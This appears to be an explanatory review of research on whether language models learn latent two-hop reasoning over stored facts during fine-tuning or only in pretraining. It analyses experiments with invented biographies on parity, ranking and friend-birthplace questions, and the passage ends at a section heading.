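# Can fine-tuning teach a language model to reason in two steps over facts in its weights, or must pretraining do it?

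## Two-hop questions, facts in weights and the stages of training

Latent two-hop reasoning is a language model's ability to combine two facts stored in its weights without writing out the steps in between. Models often lack this ability even when they can recite both facts. A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and developers then adjust it in shorter stages called fine-tuning. Researchers disagree on whether fine-tuning can teach latent two-hop reasoning or pretraining must. The answer matters to developers, who must decide when to add reasoning examples to the training data. It also matters for safety because, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, people can oversee an AI system by reading its reasoning only if the system needs to write it down.

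### Ann, Ben and the bridge between two facts

Suppose a model's training text contains four facts about an invented family: Ann was born in October, Ann's brother is Ben, Ben was born in Leeds, and Ben was born in May. Each is a one-hop fact, meaning a single stored association, and "Where was Ben born?" is a one-hop question.

"Where was Ann's brother born?" is a two-hop question. Answering it takes one step from Ann to her brother Ben and another from Ben to his birthplace, Leeds. Ben is the bridge entity, and the question doesn't name him. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) write this as e₃ = r₂(r₁(e₁)), where the relation r₁ takes the starting entity e₁ to the bridge e₂, and the relation r₂ takes the bridge to the answer e₃. In the question about Ann, r₁ is "brother of" and r₂ is "birth city of". Their example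 is the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

"Was Ann born in an even month?" looks simpler than a two-hop question. This fact-plus-operation question takes one stored fact, that Ann was born in October, and a simple operation on it, since October is the tenth month and ten is even. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) put such questions to small models trained on invented biographies. The models did badly unless they wrote the month down first or trained on thousands of examples. This poor performance is more surprising than poor performance on two-hop questions, because the last step here is a rule about twelve months that holds for everybody, whereas the last step of a two-hop question is a fact about one person that may have appeared in a single document.

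In all these cases, the facts are in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and not in the prompt. If the prompt stated that Ann's brother is Ben and that Ben was born in Leeds, the model could answer without recalling either fact. Answering that way is a related but different skill, and some of the evidence covers only that. For example, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), a later part of the same series, runs a two-hop test on newly pretrained models. The prompt gives three people's birth years, adds that three other people were born in the same year as one of them, and asks for one of those years, so the model doesn't need to recall any of these facts from its weights.

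Asked where Ann's brother was born, a model uses a chain of thought if it writes "Ann's brother is Ben, and Ben was born in Leeds", and latent reasoning if it works out the answer and writes only "Leeds". Experimenters use instructions to control which one the model uses. Balesni and colleagues, for example, tell it either to go step by step or to answer directly with no other text. A model can also combine the two. Allen-Zhu notes that a model that takes two hops within each written step could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same length of text as a model that takes one.

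### One pass through the layers

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta used in several of the experiments, has 32. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the list. According to earlier research, facts are stored mostly in these feed-forward networks. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token and outputs one.

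Information moves only upward through the layers during a pass, so the order of the facts matters. To answer "Leeds" in a single pass, the model has to turn "Ann's brother" into Ben in a lower layer and Ben into Leeds in a higher one. If the network stores Ben's birth city only in layer 10 and Ann's brother only in layer 20, it identifies Ben too late to look up his birth city, as Balesni and colleagues explain. A chain of thought avoids this problem because once the model has written "Ben", the bridge entity is part of the input, and the next pass can use it from the bottom layer.

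The intermediate answer to a two-hop question sometimes shows up in a model's internal state. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) translated the internal state of the 3B version of Llama 3 at each layer into the nearest words in its vocabulary. When the model correctly gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in earlier layers than the Spanish one. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The method could miss an intermediate answer that the network encodes in some other way, but a correct final answer alone is still poor evidence that the model took two hops.

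### The stages of training

Pretraining teaches an untrained network to predict the next token in a very large body of web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Continued pretraining, which developers also call mid-training, keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. For recent coding models, it runs to hundreds of billions of tokens, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). Continued pretraining can also update a finished model's knowledge.

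Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example questions with good answers. Pretraining scores the model on every token, while SFT commonly scores it only on the answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, does this by leaving the user's side of each conversation out of the scoring.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scale and B and A are long, thin matrices, and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 (sixteen columns in B, sixteen rows in A) trains about 131,000. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and falls behind once the data exceed what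 the added matrices can hold. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), LoRA of sufficient rank also did as well as full training when continuing to pretrain a 1B model on new knowledge.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. A checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Thinking Machines estimates that when an attempt is thousands of tokens long, this provides about a thousand times less information per token than supervised training. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted two-digit secrets in training records and trained the same LoRA both ways. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secret information, while RL stored none because the model hardly ever guessed a secret by chance and so earned no reward for it.

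The stages of training differ greatly in length. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the figures for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, two open models, and the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives those for K2-Horizon, the largest of the three.

| Model | Pretraining | Continued pretraining | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion tokens | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
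| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion of SFT, plus RL |

The difference is smaller when measured in time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining and continued pretraining of the 32B model together took about 47 days, and everything after took about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings.

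So "short" is relative. The SFT of K2-Horizon is longer than the whole continued pretraining of Olmo 3, while Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on 68,580 question-and-answer pairs, most of them rewordings of one another. The data overlap too, since the Olmo 3 team puts instructions and written-out reasoning into continued pretraining to prepare the model for later stages. Allen-Zhu counts full fine-tuning as continued pretraining when it runs about as long as pretraining. That is reasonable, but if every fine-tuning run long enough to succeed counts as pretraining, the claim that fine-tuning cannot teach the skill becomes true by definition, so the claim must specify an amount of training to have any content.

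### What "learned by fine-tuning" can mean

A model can learn from fine-tuning in three senses, and an answer about one of them settles little about the others.

The least disputed point is that fine-tuning can add facts. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA matrices on random strings of tokens, which general knowledge can't help predict, and found that the matrices stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Full fine-tuning of the same small model stored just under 4. A birth month takes fewer than 4 bits, so storage is no obstacle in experiments with a few hundred invented people. But models learn some facts faster than others. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned the code numbers of medical terms, and how quickly it learned each pairing depended strongly on whether pretraining had already left a weak trace of it.

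Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning can teach a model the skill of combining facts. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on "Where was Ann's brother born?" and the same question about many other families, each with its answer. If it can then answer the question for a new family whose facts it has learned only one at a time, it has learned something general. If it can answer only for the families it trained on, it has just learned more facts about where particular people's brothers were born.

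Fine-tuning can also draw out a skill the model already has. A pretrained model may be able to make both hops but fail to show it, perhaps because it does not treat the prompt as a request for a bare answer. A little SFT then teaches it to respond as expected, and its scores jump. Developers often describe their work this way. *Rufus-Air*, for example, says that a strong SFT stage "elicits much of the model's capability". One way to distinguish this from learning a new skill is to test the model before any fine-tuning, with worked examples in the prompt (Khandelwal and Pavlick use ten) to show the answer format. If the model already answers new two-hop questions about facts from pretraining, later fine-tuning did not have to build the skill.

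The answer can differ between these senses within one experiment. In the work of Balesni and colleagues, models recalled the facts that fine-tuning had added but could not combine two of them without a chain of thought. That failure alone doesn't show whether the models lacked the skill of combining facts or had it but could not apply it to facts learned so late in training.

### The compositionality gap and a fair test

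In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, now the usual name and measure for this failure. It is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers both one-hop questions correctly. If a model knows both facts for 100 families but can directly name the brother's birth city for only 40 of them, the gap is 60%.

Press and colleagues found such a gap in the GPT-3 models. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it again on newer models from 2024 and 2025, using two kinds of factual question, a translation task and an arithmetic task. The gap was 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model they tested, 39% in the largest, and 49% in OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, still had a gap of 18%.

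The gap can mislead when questions are about real people and places, because experimenters don't control the model's training data, which may state the combined fact outright. Controlled experiments therefore use invented facts, and the good ones take several precautions.

Two-hop questions depend first on recall. A model can have seen a fact many times and still be unable to answer a question about it. In earlier work that Allen-Zhu and Li summarise, models pretrained on a single fixed biography per person answered only 9.7% of one-hop questions about people held back from fine-tuning. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, the figure was over 96%. Direction also matters. A model that learns "A is B" generally cannot infer "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. For example, a model that has only read "Ann's brother is Ben" may be unable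 to say whose brother Ben is. A two-hop question that needs the fact in reverse therefore tests for this separate failure.

The experimenter must also keep some people out of the two-hop training examples. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 married couples, each with the birth city of one spouse. For 450 couples, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the model could learn what such questions ask for. For the other 243, it contained only the one-hop facts, and only these couples counted in the test. Other designs are stricter, and a model that passes this test might fail them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, keep a whole population out of every compositional example, both in pretraining and afterwards. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*,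 ask about bridge entities that appear in no two-hop training example.

Shortcuts are harder to exclude when the facts are real. A model asked for the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located can guess the country from the word "Washington" without knowing anything about the university. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) asks two other language models to guess the bridge entity, here the country, from the name alone, and drops the question if either succeeds. It keeps questions with bridges like Israel, Natalie Portman's birth country, which neither model guesses from the name.

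Scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a model could get by guessing. Guessing gets 50% on the even-month question. On "Was Ann born in a later month than Ben?", always answering no gets 54.2%, because two people share a birth month one time in twelve and "no" is correct in those cases. Balesni and colleagues add a more sensitive check. They compare the probability the model assigns to the right answers with the probability it assigns to the same answers shuffled among the questions. If the two match, the model doesn't favour the right city even slightly.

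Balesni and colleagues stress that using invented facts has a weakness too. Training on a few thousand artificial sentences at a late stage is very different from how a large model acquires most of its knowledge, so a failure may be due to the experimental set-up.

There are three competing explanations for the results. Allen-Zhu holds that a model without the basic skill at the end of pretraining will not learn it in a short fine-tuning stage. The findings of Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model gets the skill from pretraining but can apply it to a fact added by fine-tuning. The third view is that the stage matters less than how training presents the facts, for instance whether the two appear in the same document or whether the bridge entity ever appears in a compositional example.

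## The view that fine-tuning comes too late: parity and ranking questions

The main experimental evidence for Allen-Zhu's view is that small models need thousands of examples to answer even-month questions without writing the month down. Allen-Zhu and Li published this finding in 2023 and extended the experiments in 2024. Allen-Zhu went further in a 2025 paper on network design, calling the manipulation of stored knowledge "a skill that must be learned during pretraining", and in 2026 advised developers to put reasoning examples into pretraining data early.

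### Why the people are invented

If a model wrongly answers whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year, it may not know the year, it may not know what "odd" means, or it may know both and fail to combine them. If it answers correctly, it may have memorized the answer from a web page. Allen-Zhu and Li study only the case where the model knows both the year and what "odd" means, and they designed their data to exclude the other cases.

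The dataset describes 100,000 invented people. Each has a full name, a birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. The employer determines the city where the person works. A program turned each fact into a sentence, with about 50 templates for each kind of fact. For the experiments on parity and ranking, each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

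The model was a 12-layer GPT-2, a small and fairly old design, with a newer method of tracking word positions. It was pretrained only on the biographies, for 80,000 steps of 96 sequences, or about 3.9 billion tokens. It could give nearly every birth date and 98% of majors after some training on recall questions about other people.

Allen-Zhu and Li then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on questions about a group of 2,500 to 50,000 people, and tested it on the same kind of question about 50,000 other people. Pretraining had included the test people's biographies, so the model had their birth months in its weights, but its training had not included parity questions about any of them.

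The questions about months were whether a person was born in an even month, which of two people was born later in the year, and by how many months. Each major had an arbitrary "luckiness" from 0 to 99, such as 0 for Computer Science, 28 for Communications and 99 for Music. The model had to say which of two people had the luckier major, or give the remainder when a major's luckiness is divided by 5, which is 3 for Communications. The biographies contain no luckiness values, so the model had to learn them from the fine-tuning questions.

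### Accuracy with and without the fact written down

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of right answers when the model answered at once. The second is the percentage when it wrote the month or major first, as in "October. Yes." The written fact, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a hint, is a chain of thought one or two words long.

| People in training group | Even month? | Later month? | Luckiness, remainder by 5 | Luckier major? |
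|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 54.2 | 20.0 | 50.5 |
| 2,500 | 60.4 / 77.8 | 53.7 / 65.4 | – | – |
| 5,000 | 67.3 / 87.3 | 59.2 / 75.5 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 75.9 / 94.2 | 65.4 / 87.7 | 23.6 / 86.4 | 52.5 / 88.8 |
| 25,000 | 86.4 / 98.6 | 75.6 / 96.7 | 24.6 / 96.7 | 52.2 / 96.4 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 / 99.5 | 85.6 / 99.0 | 31.6 / 99.3 | 53.9 / 99.6 |

A learner who already knew everyone's birth month would only have to learn which of the twelve months count as even. If it saw people in random order, it would need about 37 people on average to see every month at least once. The model had 10,000 people to learn from and still got almost a quarter of the answers wrong.

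Even that score overstates the model's ability, because a coin toss gets half of these questions right. Suppose the model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, and an accuracy of 75.9% gives k = 2 × 0.759 − 1, or about 0.52. On this assumption, the model answers correctly without guessing for 52% of people and guesses correctly for another 24%. With 25,000 people in the training group, k rises to 73%, and with 50,000 to 91%. This is only one way to read the score, since the model might instead favour the right answer slightly for everybody.

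Allen-Zhu and Li use the same arithmetic to explain the scores with hints. After training on 10,000 people, the model wrote the right month for 91.0% of the test group. If it always answered correctly after writing the right month and guessed after writing a wrong one, it would score 95.5%. It scored 94.2%, so it had learned the parity rule almost perfectly, and most of its mistakes came from writing the wrong month.

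The main argument for this view is that the model often cannot answer whether Ann was born in an even month unless it first writes "October". It fails even though it can recall that Ann was born in October, can classify October as an even month, and has had far more examples than the rule requires.

The results from the smaller training groups are weaker evidence because recall suffered there too. After training on 2,500 people, the model wrote the right month for only 64.5% of the test group. A second version, which had practised recall questions beforehand and could give almost every birth date, reached only 69.1%. Fine-tuning on a small group seems to have made the model worse at retrieving facts about the rest, so part of the poor parity score is due to failed recall.

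That problem is nearly gone with 25,000 people, where the model wrote the right month 97.8% of the time but got only 86.4% of parity questions right without writing it. The gap was larger for majors. With 50,000 people in training, the model named the right major for 99.2% of the test group but gave the right remainder for only 31.6%, when guessing gets 20%.

Questions that ask for a difference are harder than those that ask for a ranking. With 50,000 people, the model correctly said how many months apart two birthdays were 67.2% of the time. It scored 1.1% on the difference between the luckiness of two majors, where guessing gets 1%. When it wrote the two majors first, it scored 98.4%.

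### Practice with hints, and practice with recall

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether practice at writing out a fact before answering teaches a model to answer without writing it. They added hints to half of the training examples. A special token indicated whether the model should write the fact first or answer directly, and they tested it both ways.

Training with hints barely improved the model's answers without them. With 10,000 people, parity accuracy without a hint rose from 75.9% to 80.3%, still far below the 94.2% that the same model reached when it wrote the month. With 50,000 people, accuracy on the remainders rose from 31.6% to 34.2%. Allen-Zhu and Li summarise this as no improvement. That is slightly too strong for parity, since the gain appears at every size of training group, even though the model saw only half as many examples without hints. But the gain is small, and developers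 still need the model to write the fact down when it answers.

Practising recall beforehand made even less difference on the parity question. With 10,000 people, the model that had practised questions like "What is Ann's birth date?" scored 76.4%, against 75.9% without the practice. On the luckier-major question with 50,000 people, it scored 53.6% with the practice and 53.9% without. For these two questions, the results rule out the objection that the model had the facts but had not yet learned to retrieve them when questioned.

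Recall practice changed the scores on some other questions substantially, but not always for the better. With 50,000 people, it raised the score for the difference between two birth months from 67.2% to 78.1%. With 10,000 people, it lowered the score for giving the luckiness of a person's major from 30.1% to 8.9%. In a repeat with a Llama-style network of the same size, recall practice raised the score for the later-month question with 50,000 people from 64.3% to 82.9%. The Llama-style network also learned parity faster, reaching 86.3% with 10,000 people, compared with 75.9% for GPT-2. The exact number of examples needed therefore depends on the network.

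### Parts of facts and the order of facts

Some failures appeared before any operation was involved. In their slides for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, Allen-Zhu and Li report a model that gave the full birth date of every test person but the birth year alone for only about 20%. The biographies always write dates in the American order, as in "October 2, 1996". The model has learned to produce the year after the month and day, and it struggles to go to the year straight from the name. (The parity questions avoid this difficulty, because the month comes first.)

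The order of whole facts can matter in the same way. When every biography named a person's company before the company's city, a model answered 98% of questions correctly if asked for the company and then the city, but 5% if asked for the city first. Each company has just one city, so during pretraining the model could predict the city from the company name it had just read, without connecting the city to the person. Giving the city first therefore requires two hops, from the person to the company (the bridge entity) and from the company to the city.

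Shuffling the sentences in the biographies let the model answer almost perfectly in either order. This is good evidence that the pretraining text affects what fine-tuning can later bring out, but not that pretraining taught the model to take two hops. In shuffled biographies the city often comes before the company, so the model has to store the person's city as a separate fact and can then answer in one hop.

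### A larger model and 2.5 million people

To check whether a larger model would succeed where the 12-layer model had failed, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the tests on a network about five and a half times as large, built on the Mistral design. They pretrained it on biographies of 5 million invented people, with practically unlimited rewordings of each biography, and fine-tuned it on as many as 2.5 million of those people.

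On the luckier-major question, the larger model scored 51.4% with 50,000 people in training, 52.8% with 250,000, 63.8% with a million and 69.7% with 2.5 million. The version with recall practice reached 73.0%. Guessing gets 50.5%, so a score of 69.7% is equivalent to knowing the answer in 39% of cases and guessing in the rest, and the score was still rising as people were added. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the result at 2.5 million as barely better than guessing, which understates it.

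The description does fit the question of how much luckier one major is than another. Guessing scores 1% on this question, and the larger model scored 1.2% after training on 2.5 million people, or 3.8% with recall practice. It scored 78.9% when it wrote out the majors before answering.

The variety of people seems to help more than the amount of training. Every fine-tuning run lasted 50,000 steps of 48 sequences, whatever the size of the training group. If each sequence held one question, a model trained on 10,000 people saw each parity question about 240 times, and a model trained on 50,000 saw each about 48 times. The model trained on 50,000 people did much better. Repeating the same questions lets a model memorise the answers for those people, while training on new people makes it more likely to use the birth month.

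The share of the population in the training group seems to matter less. A training group of fifty thousand people is half of the smaller population and 1% of the larger one, but accuracy on the luckier-major question was close to guessing in both. The comparison is loose because the networks also differ.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried their questions on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They used 4,779 people from Wikipedia whose birth dates the older GPT-3.5 had given correctly, and told GPT-4 to answer only yes or no. GPT-4 could recall 99% of the birth dates, but when asked whether a person was born in an even month, it was right only 50.7% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

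When asked which of two people was born earlier, GPT-4 scored 81.6% for pairs from any period, 71.1% for pairs born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for pairs born between 1900 and 1910, where guessing gets 54.5%. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the decline reflects how many relevant examples GPT-4 was trained on. Another explanation is that GPT-4 could place each person only roughly in time, which would be enough to order a medieval king and a film star but not two people born three years apart.

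GPT-4 could say whether two small numbers in its prompt had an even sum without writing the sum down, but it had trouble when it had to recall the numbers.

Allen-Zhu and Li reported that GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 still failed on individual examples in October 2024, as did Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 later. More recent models can add numbers they recall without writing them down, which makes it hard to defend Allen-Zhu and Li's suggestion at the time that the weakness may be inherent in language models and that scaling won't easily overcome it. The GPT-4 tests are also weak evidence about fine-tuning, since nobody outside OpenAI knew which questions of this kind the model's training had included, so the argument rests on the controlled experiments.

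### Slow learning and the missing comparison

Allen-Zhu and Li state the result most starkly in their ICLR slides, where they write that manipulating knowledge is "impossible" without a chain of thought and give parity accuracy as 50%. On the same slide, they add that high accuracy takes extremely large amounts of fine-tuning data, for instance 25,000 samples for the twelve months.

The second statement is the accurate one. With 50,000 people in the training group, the model was right about 95.3% of the test group, people it had never had a parity question about. It cannot have memorised those answers, so it must have used their birth months. It had learned each of those months separately in pretraining, and no example had combined them with the parity rule. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to use held-out facts without writing them out, which is impossible on a strict version of the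 "too late" view. The results still support a weaker version, that fine-tuning needs a large number of examples to teach this.

Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's questions merely rename a fact, such as those asking for the number of a person's birth month (10 for October) or the luckiness of a person's major. The model learned these quickly. With 10,000 people in training, it gave the month's number correctly 91.6% of the time, or 91% after correcting for guessing. The corrected figures were lower for the remainder when that number is divided by 6 (72%) and for whether it is odd or even (52%). For majors, with 50,000 people, the corrected figures were 92% for luckiness, 30% for its remainder when divided by 20, and about 15% for its remainder when divided by 5. The model did worse when more months or majors shared an answer.

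Allen-Zhu and Li set the renaming questions aside as rephrasing, but the luckiness question has a two-hop form. The model has to connect Ann to Communications, a link it learned in pretraining, and Communications to 28, a link it learned in fine-tuning. More than nine times in ten, it does this for new people without writing the major. So even LoRA can attach a new association to a fact in the weights, provided the model has met every major in training and each major has its own answer.

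One possible reason is how much each example teaches. Only one major has a luckiness of 28, so an example with that answer clearly shows that the major matters. Twenty majors leave a remainder of 3, so an example with that answer is much less informative. The model can also fit the remainder examples more easily by memorising one of five answers for each person in the training group. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this explanation. If it is right, parity would be slow to learn at any stage, including pretraining, and the lateness of the fine-tuning would not be the cause.

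Allen-Zhu and Li's choice of fine-tuning method also leaves some doubt. They applied LoRA to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and to two of the matrices in each attention step. They left the feed-forward networks, where earlier research places most stored facts, unchanged. A method that could alter those networks might connect facts more easily. They answer that full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, does even worse, citing earlier experiments in which it overfitted to the training questions. They give no figures for it on parity or ranking, so their reply is reasonable but not conclusive.

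A larger gap is that the model never learns parity or ranking during pretraining in any of the experiments, including those in the appendices. To show that fine-tuning comes too late, one would mix the parity questions about the training group into the biographies from the beginning, and compare the result with training on the same questions afterwards. The paper shows that fine-tuning is an inefficient way to teach these operations to a model pretrained only on biographies, but not that pretraining would be more efficient.

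Allen-Zhu and Li did use this kind of mixed training for other purposes, with conflicting results. When each person had only a single, fixed biography, mixing recall questions into pretraining gave over 85% accuracy on new people, compared with 9.7% when the questions came after pretraining. This is the best support for their view in these experiments, although it concerns plain recall. They also mixed in questions that run backwards, such as who was born on a given date in a given city, but accuracy stayed near zero unless they rewrote the biographies to put some of the facts before the name. This failure is the reversal curse, so it doesn't predict what would happen with parity.

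Two other experiments come closer to the missing run. Allen-Zhu trained small models from scratch to solve chains of addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23 in a single pass. The models had to memorise the tables for these operations and apply them several times in a row without writing anything. This tests manipulation of stored knowledge starting in pretraining, but the knowledge is a set of arithmetic tables that every problem uses, not a fact about one person among 100,000.

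*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) is closer to the ranking questions. A transformer was trained from scratch on facts about roughly 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, along with about seven comparisons between entities for each individual fact. Long after it had memorised its training examples, it began to compare entities correctly, even on facts that had not appeared in any training comparison. So a model can learn to compare entities without writing out the steps when its training includes comparisons from the start. However, this took very long training on abstract symbols, and the experiment had no second model that received the comparisons late.

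## What pretraining text must contain: questions about a friend's birthday

Karmim and colleagues put combined examples into pretraining for two-hop questions, which the parity experiments never do. From the start of pretraining, their text joins pairs of facts about half of an invented population. They then test the model with two-hop questions about both halves. They conclude that a model can answer such questions only about people whose facts were joined in the pretraining text. Their numbers support this, but the details suggest that even for those people the model mostly recalls a stored answer instead of reasoning in two steps.

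### Two populations of 50,000 people

Karmim and colleagues started from Allen-Zhu and Li's design of 100,000 invented people with six attributes each, and gave every person one friend and one enemy. "When was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" is a two-hop question, and his friend, Delia Crane, is the bridge entity. Each person has 16 such questions, eight about the friend and eight about the enemy, which cover that person's six attributes and their own friend and enemy.

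The 100,000 people form two groups of 50,000, exposed and held-out, and each person's friend and enemy come from that person's own group. Everyone has biographies in five wordings, with the facts in varying order. Only the exposed group also appears in compositional text, so no held-out person is the start, the bridge or the answer of a compositional example.

Karmim and colleagues trained their main model, the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), from scratch on 39.3 billion tokens. When the training data had no compositional text, this meant about 650 passes over the biographies. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on one-hop and two-hop questions about 75% of the exposed people, and tested it on questions about the other 25% and about the held-out half.

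They compared nine kinds of added pretraining text. The most informative difference is whether the text names the bridge entity, which here is the friend. One version reads "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", and the other reads "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". They also wrote both versions as triples, a database notation with labelled fields for a person, a relation and a value. The table gives the percentage of right answers, and "exposed" refers to the people left out of fine-tuning.

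| Compositional text in pretraining | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, held-out | One-hop, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 93–97 |
| Sentences naming the bridge | 8 | 1 | 89 |
| Sentences omitting the bridge | 62 | 1 | 75 |
| Both kinds of sentence | 73 | 1 | 79 |
| Triples naming the bridge | 8 | 2 | 38 |
| Triples omitting the bridge | 79 | 1 | 40 |
| Both kinds of triple | 79 | 1 | 50 |
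| Both kinds of sentence and of triple | 83 | 1 | 83 |

The 8% scores are probably guesses. For exposed people, an answer counts as right if its first token is right. For a birthday, that token is the month, which a model can guess correctly one time in twelve. When Karmim and colleagues counted only questions where the model knew both facts, the two conditions that always name the bridge scored zero.

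### Why naming the friend does not help

Text that spells out how Marcus leads to Ashford fails to teach the model to make that connection, even though it makes the connection clearer to a reader, because pretraining only teaches the model to predict the next token. In the sentence that omits Delia Crane, the model has only "Marcus Halloway's friend" from which to predict "Ashford", so it can improve its prediction only by linking Marcus's friend to Ashford in its weights.

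In the longer sentence, Delia Crane's name comes just before her birthplace, so the model can predict "Ashford" from her name alone, using a fact it already has from her biography. The model practices naming Marcus's friend and recalling where Delia was born, each of which takes one hop. Allen-Zhu and Li's hints had much the same weakness, since writing out the month before answering did little to teach models to answer without doing so.

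Karmim and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity inside the models. Like Khandelwal and Pavlick, they translated the internal state at each layer into words, using the state at the word "friend" in the question. In the model trained on sentences that name the friend, the right name showed up strongly, but the model answered only 8% of two-hop questions. In the model trained on triples that omit the friend, the name hardly showed up, yet the model answered 79%.

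A model can therefore name the bridge entity without using it. The name's probability rose steadily towards the last layer, as would be expected if the model was only predicting the word that followed "friend" in its training text. The successful model, in which the name was missing, may represent Delia in a form that the method cannot read, or it may get from Marcus to Ashford without representing her.

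### Had the model already read the answers?

The evidence favours the view that the model answers without first recalling who the friend is. Karmim and colleagues left the exposed test people out of the fine-tuning questions, but not out of the compositional pretraining text. They drew that text from the whole exposed half and describe no step that holds back particular combinations. Their example, "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", answers one of the questions they would later ask about Marcus.

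The amount of text fits this reading. Adding the sentences that omit the bridge increased the distinct text from 60 million tokens to about 130 million, or roughly 1,400 extra tokens per exposed person. The biographies use about 600 tokens per person to state eight facts in five wordings each, which is about 15 tokens per statement. At that length, 1,400 tokens would cover all 16 combinations more than five times.

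A model trained on such text can store the birthplace of Marcus's friend as one more fact about Marcus, like his own birthplace. This shortcut turns the two-hop question into a one-hop question, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model to retrieve the stored fact.

Three-hop questions are a better test for exposed people, because the pretraining text doesn't contain the answers. To say where the enemy of Marcus's friend was born, the model has to combine facts that the text never combines in that way. Accuracy on these questions stayed between 4% and 15%, even in models that correctly answered about 80% of two-hop questions about the same people. Three hops are harder than two, so this doesn't prove that the models can't reason in two hops. But if they had learned a general way of chaining facts, it should have helped at least somewhat on three-hop questions.

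The best model's accuracy is also hard to explain by real two-hop reasoning. It answered 83% of two-hop questions correctly but could name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time. If it had to identify the friend before finding the friend's birthday, its errors in naming the friend should have lowered its two-hop score. On questions where it had answered both one-hop questions correctly, its two-hop score should have been higher than its overall score, but it was only 60%. These comparisons are rough, because the 60% figures appear to come from stricter scoring than the 83%, but they are what one would expect if the model answered from a separately stored fact.

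Karmim and colleagues similarly suggest in their conclusion that the added text creates "entity-specific associations rather than a reusable composition logic".

### The failure on held-out people

The result for held-out people is firmer, although the added text also damaged the models' memory of them. When all the added text was in triples, one-hop accuracy fell from over 90% to between 38% and 50%, so some two-hop failures in those conditions are failures to recall the facts.

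Lost recall cannot explain most of the failure, though. A model that knew 40% of the facts would know both facts for about 16% of two-hop questions, assuming that knowing one is independent of knowing the other, but it answered only 1% correctly. In the condition with the best two-hop results, the model still had 83% one-hop accuracy, which implies that it knew both facts for about 69% of questions, but it also answered only 1% correctly. In all nine conditions, the models answered none of the questions correctly when they knew both facts.

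Dilution can't be the whole explanation for the damage. Karmim and colleagues attribute the damage to it because biographies made up only 30% of each training batch in most conditions. But with the same 30% share, one-hop accuracy on held-out people was 89% when the added text named the bridge in sentences and 38% when it named the bridge in triples. Perhaps fine-tuning on exposed people taught the model to answer from facts it had learned as triples, which the held-out people didn't have, but nobody has tested this.

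Larger models did no better. Versions of GPT-2 with 354 million and 774 million parameters answered 94% of one-hop questions about held-out people and 1% of two-hop questions. But their pretraining included no compositional text, so this result doesn't show whether a larger model would transfer the ability from exposed people to held-out ones. Changing the rank of the LoRA matrices made little difference, and full fine-tuning made the model forget the held-out people's facts.

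The scores for people used in fine-tuning are less certain than the zeros for held-out people. Each comes from a single run, and the appendix gives two different figures for the same condition. After pretraining on sentences that omit the bridge, accuracy on the people used in fine-tuning is 75% in the full results but at most 37% in the comparison of LoRA settings.

### Does success on exposed people show a skill?

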